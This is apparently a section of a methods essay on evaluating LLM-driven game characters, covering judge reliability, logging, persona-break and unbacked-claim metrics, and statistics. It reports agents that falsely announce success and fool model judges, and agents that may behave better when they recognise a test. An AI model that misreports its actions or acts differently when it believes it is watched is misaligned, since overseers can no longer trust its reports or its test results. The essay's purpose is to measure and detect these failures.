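A studio that wanted to test its gate guard would find few methods it could copy. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) screened 377 academic records and analysed 42 papers on game characters and similar agents, published between 2023 and early 2026. Sixteen of these papers don't compare their system with anything. Nineteen compare it with a version that lacks some component, such as memory, and only seven compare it with scripted dialogue or a static character.

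The papers also measure different things. Some report how often the agent finished a task, some how much its words overlap with a reference text, and others scores from one of several questionnaires about the player's experience. As Mian and colleagues point out, nobody can rank a system with 85% task success against one that scored 3.8 on a questionnaire. The user studies typically had 25 to 30 participants, often students in one place. The experiments are also hard to rerun, because 32 papers don't include their prompts and eight don't properly identify the model.

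Researchers listed the validity of evaluation as an open problem in 33 of the papers, more often than hallucination (26) or slow replies (24).

Only 15 of the 42 papers describe characters that both talk and act, so most of this literature couldn't have detected a speech–action gap. (The study's figures for tool use are less clear. One table counts 20 papers with tool-using agents and another counts seven with tool or function calling.)

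### What players notice

In *Symbolically Scaffolded Play*, Figueiredo and Elumeze (2025) tested whether players notice a better persona prompt. They built a voice-controlled detective game in which GPT-4o played an interviewer and two murder suspects. Ten people each played two versions for about half an hour. One version gave the characters detailed traits, rules and emotional states, and the other gave them short role descriptions.

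After each session, the players answered 28 questions about qualities such as believability and consistency. None of the answers differed reliably between the versions. Players did notice delays and contradictions, and some had trouble working out when to press the talk button. They liked the suspects' improvising but found it risky, and they found the interviewer's consistency reassuring. This suggests that players forgive unpredictability more readily in a suspect than in the character who gives them their task.

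A test with ten players can rule out only a large difference, as Figueiredo and Elumeze acknowledge, and first-time players were busy learning the controls. The biggest gap counted against the detailed prompt, which players rated 3.43 out of 5 for repetitive or unnatural content, compared with 2.57 for the short one. This gap could easily be chance.

Contradictions are also hard to score. In the game, a suspect named Mark falsely confesses to a murder that his lover Sarah committed. If a player catches Mark contradicting the evidence, the contradiction may be an error by the model or a clue that his confession is false.

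Figueiredo and Elumeze then redesigned the prompts and had GPT-4o score the results. The redesign lowered the suspects' relevance scores from 3.50 to 2.85 out of 4, and they concluded that a tight structure works for the interviewer but hurts the suspects. That fits what the players said, but GPT-4o was grading its own lines, and the comparison with human raters is still to come.

### How far to trust a judge

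Few teams can afford to have people read every turn of a long game, so a language model usually does it. A judge of role-play should at least be able to tell who is speaking. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing models a line from a known character and a reply, mostly from novels and scripts, and asking who gave the reply. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time. Twenty people averaged 90.8% on questions that another model had confidently got wrong.

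In one example, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and someone replies. A later version of Gemini identified the speaker as Hermione because the reply sounded measured. A judge that relies on tone in this way could miss echoing.

The test probably understates how well judges would do on a game log, because a log names every speaker. Zhou and colleagues also removed the questions that were easy for another model, which left 28,565 of more than 110,000.

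Newer results are better. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), the scores GPT-5.1 gave on 200 role-play queries correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), three judges from different companies ranked the same six models as the best at playing characters, in almost the same order. But in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026), three judges agreed only moderately about role-play in individual cases, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

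These findings are compatible because judges can disagree about many individual scenes and still agree about which model is better over hundreds of them. That disagreement is tolerable for a studio choosing between models, but it is a bigger problem for anyone counting persona breaks, because judges must identify each break from a single scene.

Model judges seem to do better with specific questions. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) concerns simulated patients for medical exams. GPT-4o-mini agreed well with human evaluators on the exam checklist when the exercise involved only a patient (0.85, where 1 is perfect), but only moderately across all exercises (0.41). The human raters didn't agree with one another on how natural or fluent the dialogue was, so the judge had no clear standard to match. The samples were small.

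*TRACE Bench* (Kuaishou GameMind Lab, 2026) is a benchmark built on checklists. A language model plays the user, steers the conversation towards each point in the character's profile, and records whether the character passed. When seven people reviewed 600 of these verdicts, the majority agreed with 93% of them. This agreement is less impressive because the characters passed about 85% of the points on average, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with people roughly that often.

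#### Confident wording

Judges do especially badly when an agent falsely claims to have done something. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 1,730 failed customer-service conversations by models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In 616 of them, the agent ended by announcing success. Five judges, each tried with five prompts, could barely distinguish these conversations from real successes. Given one false success and one real one, the best combination of judge and prompt would tell which was which at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Words such as "successfully" made the judges more confident that the agent had finished the task, whether or not it had.

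A guard who roars "The gate stands open!" when it is shut would probably fool the same judges. So it makes sense to have a language model identify only what the guard claimed and an ordinary program check that claim against the game state. Letting the judge look things up may also help, but *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that gather evidence with tools, found uneven gains.

### What to log on every turn

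The harness should save the full prompt, the agent's reasoning, speech, calls and call results, and the game state after each turn. An evaluator needs the call results to tell whether the gate opened or the winch jammed. A bluff may look like a mistake if the evaluator can't read the agent's reasoning. The prompt shows whether the guard ignored the captain's order or never received it.

The reasoning needs cautious reading, because, as the maze experiment suggested, a written reason may be a justification after the fact.

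The table shows how an evaluator could use the log to sort the guard's earlier failures and its one deliberate lie.

| What the guard does | What to compare | Count it as |
|---|---|---|
| Narrates opening the gate, makes no call | Speech and calls | Unbacked claim |
| Says "It's open" after the winch jams | Speech and call result | Unbacked claim |
| Says "Nobody gets in tonight" and opens the gate | Speech and calls | Contradicted call |
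| Attacks the captain it is loyal to | Calls and persona | Persona break |
| Says "As an AI, I can call open_gate" | Speech and persona | Persona break (meta-commentary) |
| Says it must find the key, then warns the captain | Speech, reasoning and later calls | In-role lie |

An evaluation needs to count the contradicted call separately. The guard in that row never claims to have opened the gate, so checking only claims would miss the contradiction.

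### Three measures

#### Persona-break rate

persona-break rate = turns with an unintended persona break / all turns the agent took

Counting persona breaks by turn rather than by remark means that one rambling speech about the prompt counts once. An agent can break persona through speech or actions, so whoever labels the turns needs to see its action calls as well as its dialogue.

The rate also depends on what happens in the game, since a guard can't take a bribe unless someone offers one. *TRACE Bench* measured this with 95 free-form conversations that the company MiniMax had published. After 102 messages, only 74% of the points in the characters' profiles had come up. When the benchmark's own tester talked to the same model, nearly all the points came up within 65 messages.

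The tester also seems to have pushed the model harder. The model failed on about 3% of the points that came up in the free conversations and 17% of those that came up with the tester. A persona-break rate therefore depends on both the agent and its partner, and two rates are comparable only if the partners were equally demanding.

#### Time to first break

Averaging the turn on which a model first breaks character can be misleading, because the average leaves out games in which it never does. Suppose model A breaks character in two games out of 20, both times on turn 5, while model B breaks character in all 20 games, each time on turn 40. The averages are 5 and 40, so B looks better, even though A stayed in character throughout the other 18 games.

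A survival curve avoids this mistake:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Here nᵢ is the number of games that reach turn i without a break, dᵢ is the number that have their first break on that turn, and S(t) estimates the share of games still unbroken after turn t. A game that ends early counts for as long as it lasted. The curve assumes that a game's ending is unrelated to how close the agent was to breaking. This may be false in the hotel talks, where agents often echoed just before closing the deal.

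#### Unbacked-claim rate

unbacked-claim rate = claimed acts with no matching successful call / all claimed acts

A match requires both the right function and the right arguments, so opening the south gate doesn't support a claim to have opened the north one. A guard's promise counts as a claimed act only once the guard says it has kept it. Acts with no corresponding function, such as polishing the scepter in LIGHT, don't count.

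Advani compared the agent's closing message with the outcome of the whole task, which is a rougher test. An agent that issued a refund but forgot to change an address might count as falsely claiming success. Matching each claim to its own call avoids this error.

The results should also report the number of claims, because an agent that rarely says what it has done will have few unbacked claims. The agent's partner may also affect how often it makes them. False success made up 45% to 47% of failures in Advani's airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system. In a game, a merchant who tries the gate before thanking the guard might have a similar effect, though a single domain is weak evidence.

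### Lies and intended breaks

Before any games start, the evaluator should write down what each character has reason to lie about and when the model should leave its role. Otherwise, the evaluator can too easily excuse a favourite model's mistakes as deliberate role-play. A false claim could then count as an in-role lie if it serves one of the listed reasons and fits the agent's reasoning or later actions, though some cases will remain unclear.

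Suppose the guard claims 40 acts in an evening and ten have no matching successful call. The unbacked-claim rate is then 25%. If four of the ten were lies to protect the captain, five were mistakes and one is unclear, the error rate is between 12.5% and 15%. Reporting all these numbers lets readers disagree about the lies without redoing the count.

A sound evaluation also has to measure how characters handle secrets. In *AntEval*, Liang, Zhu and Yang (2024) gave one character in a Dungeons & Dragons-style game knowledge that the players lacked, then calculated the share of its key points that each player could report after the conversation. A great advantage of this design is that the right answer is known. But the score rises when the character talks freely, so a character who rightly keeps a secret, such as a smuggler, would lower it.

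An evaluation needs separate scenes in which the model should break character, such as one in which a human player sincerely asks whether the guard is an AI. It should measure how often the model does so. A model that never breaks character would have a perfect persona-break rate but fail all of these scenes.

### What to compare the agent with

The most informative comparison may be with the same model in the same game without a persona, given the captain's order and the four functions but no name or temper. If it makes just as many unbacked claims, playing a character isn't the cause. Similarly, if a greedy guard and a nameless one accept the same bribes, the persona has changed the agent's wording but not its actions.

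A scripted partner says the same things in every game and never breaks character, so it can't pull the guard out of character. But scripts can contaminate the results. An early version of *TRACE Bench* started each conversation with fixed messages, and in 44.7% of runs the tester used those messages as evidence about the character. An evaluation should count only lines the agent wrote as evidence.

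Running the same model and persona in another harness shows how much of the problem comes from the surrounding program. Two harnesses usually differ in several ways, such as memory and the wording of error messages, so this comparison can show that the harness matters but not which part of it.

Testing every combination of persona, partner and harness would take eight sets of games. Changing one thing at a time from the normal setup takes only four, but it can't show whether, for example, a persona causes trouble in just one harness.

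### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when persona breaks are rare. In the echoing study, reviewers agreed with the judge 91.1% of the time. Suppose a judge is right that often, both for games with a break and for games without one, and 5% of games contain a break. Out of 1,000 games, it would correctly flag about 46 of the 50 with a break and wrongly flag about 85 of the other 950.

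share of games flagged = 0.05 × 0.911 + 0.95 × 0.089 ≈ 0.130

share of flags that are correct = (0.05 × 0.911) / 0.130 ≈ 0.35

So the judge reports breaks in 13% of games, more than twice the true rate, and only about 35% of its flags are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction. It uses the judge's sensitivity, here the share of games with breaks that it flags, and its specificity, the share of clean games that it leaves alone:

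corrected rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.130 + 0.911 − 1) / (0.911 + 0.911 − 1) ≈ 0.05

This recovers the true 5%, but only because the example assumes we know both error rates exactly. We can't get them from an overall agreement rate. If the specificity were 95%, the same 13% flag rate would mean that about 9% of games contained a break. If it were 87%, there would be almost no breaks.

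People therefore have to label some games of both kinds. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 6.5 percentage points around the corrected 5% if people check 100 clean games by hand, however many games the judge scores. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 1,000 clean games. When breaks are this rare, reading every flagged game and a random sample of the rest may be less work.

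Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against using a judge's measured errors on one model to correct its scores for another. In a test with biology questions, the judges graded Qwen 2.5's answers much more accurately than Gemma 3's. Applying the same correction to both models could then produce a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. A similar problem could arise in evaluating characters if a judge finds it harder to spot a break in character in flowery speech than in plain speech.

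A judge's false alarms add up over a long game. *TRACE Bench* permanently fails a checklist point after a single violation. If a judge applied that rule to whole games of 300 turns and wrongly flagged 1% of turns, with independent errors, about 95% of games with no violations would fail.

### How many games are enough

Twenty games of 300 turns give 6,000 turns, which sounds like plenty. But turns in the same game share a partner and a history, and one slip can lead to another, so they aren't 6,000 separate tests. The usual adjustment is

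effective turns = total turns / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 6,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.05) ≈ 376

where m is the number of turns per game and ρ is the correlation between turns in the same game. The value of 0.05 is only an illustration, and a pilot run could supply a better one. Even this weak correlation leaves the information of about 376 independent turns.

If 4% of the turns contain a break, treating all 6,000 as independent gives a 95% margin of about half a percentage point. With an effective sample size of 376, the margin is about two points, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 2% and 6%. If a second model had a rate of 7% over the same number of games, the difference could still be due to chance.

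Making the games longer hardly helps. Twenty games of 600 turns provide about as much information as 388 independent turns, and with this correlation, longer games could not raise that above 400. Forty games of 300 turns, the same total, provide as much as about 752. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore run more games, as long as each one lasts long enough for slow drift to appear.

A simpler approach, which avoids estimating ρ, is to resample whole games. This follows Fiedler's advice to resample at the unit that matches the design. The evaluator draws 20 games at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and recalculates the break rate. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the rate varies. With only 20 games, the estimate will still be rough, especially if one game contains most of the breaks.

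### When the agent recognises the test

An agent may realize it is being evaluated and behave better than it would in an ordinary game. For example, an agent playing a guard might check the gate before every claim because it suspects it is being graded. The worry is that it changes its behavior because it expects a score, not that it knows it is in a game, which human players know too.

*TRACE Bench* tries to prevent this by hiding the purpose of the conversation. Its tester must talk like an ordinary user and not mention the character's profile or the checklist. This removes the most obvious clues, but the paper's experiments measure coverage, stability and agreement with people, not whether the models guessed the purpose. A merchant who raises every rule in the guard's prompt within 30 messages may look suspicious even if he talks naturally.

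An evaluator can measure how recognizing a test affects an agent's behavior without knowing what the agent believes. The evaluator could run the same scenes with a prompt that announces a graded test, a prompt that describes an ordinary evening's play, and a prompt that says neither. If the guard makes fewer unbacked claims when it expects a grade, its normal test results are probably too favorable. If the rates are similar, recognition probably matters less, though the agent may not have believed the prompt. Logs from real games, used with the players' permission, would be a further check.

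If an agent playing a guard tells a merchant, "This is obviously a test of whether I'll follow the rules," that should count as a persona break, because the merchant hears it and a guard in this world has no reason to think about evaluations. If the same thought appears only in the agent's private reasoning, it should not count as a break, because no other character hears it and the guard may stay in character. It is still a reason to doubt whether the game represents the agent's normal behaviour.

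A good reason not to penalise the spoken remark is that it gives the evaluator useful information. A developer who trained models to lower their break rate might simply teach them to keep quiet about tests they had recognised, which would improve the score but hide that information. The best compromise is probably to count the remark as a break but label it separately, report the break rate with and without such remarks, and keep them out of any training signal. The evaluator should also compare the guard's behaviour before and after the remark. The absence of a remark doesn't prove that the agent noticed nothing.

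You can't always tell from the wording alone whether an agent is in character. A guard who looks at a badly forged seal and asks, "Did the captain send you to test me?" may be in character, because captains do test their guards.
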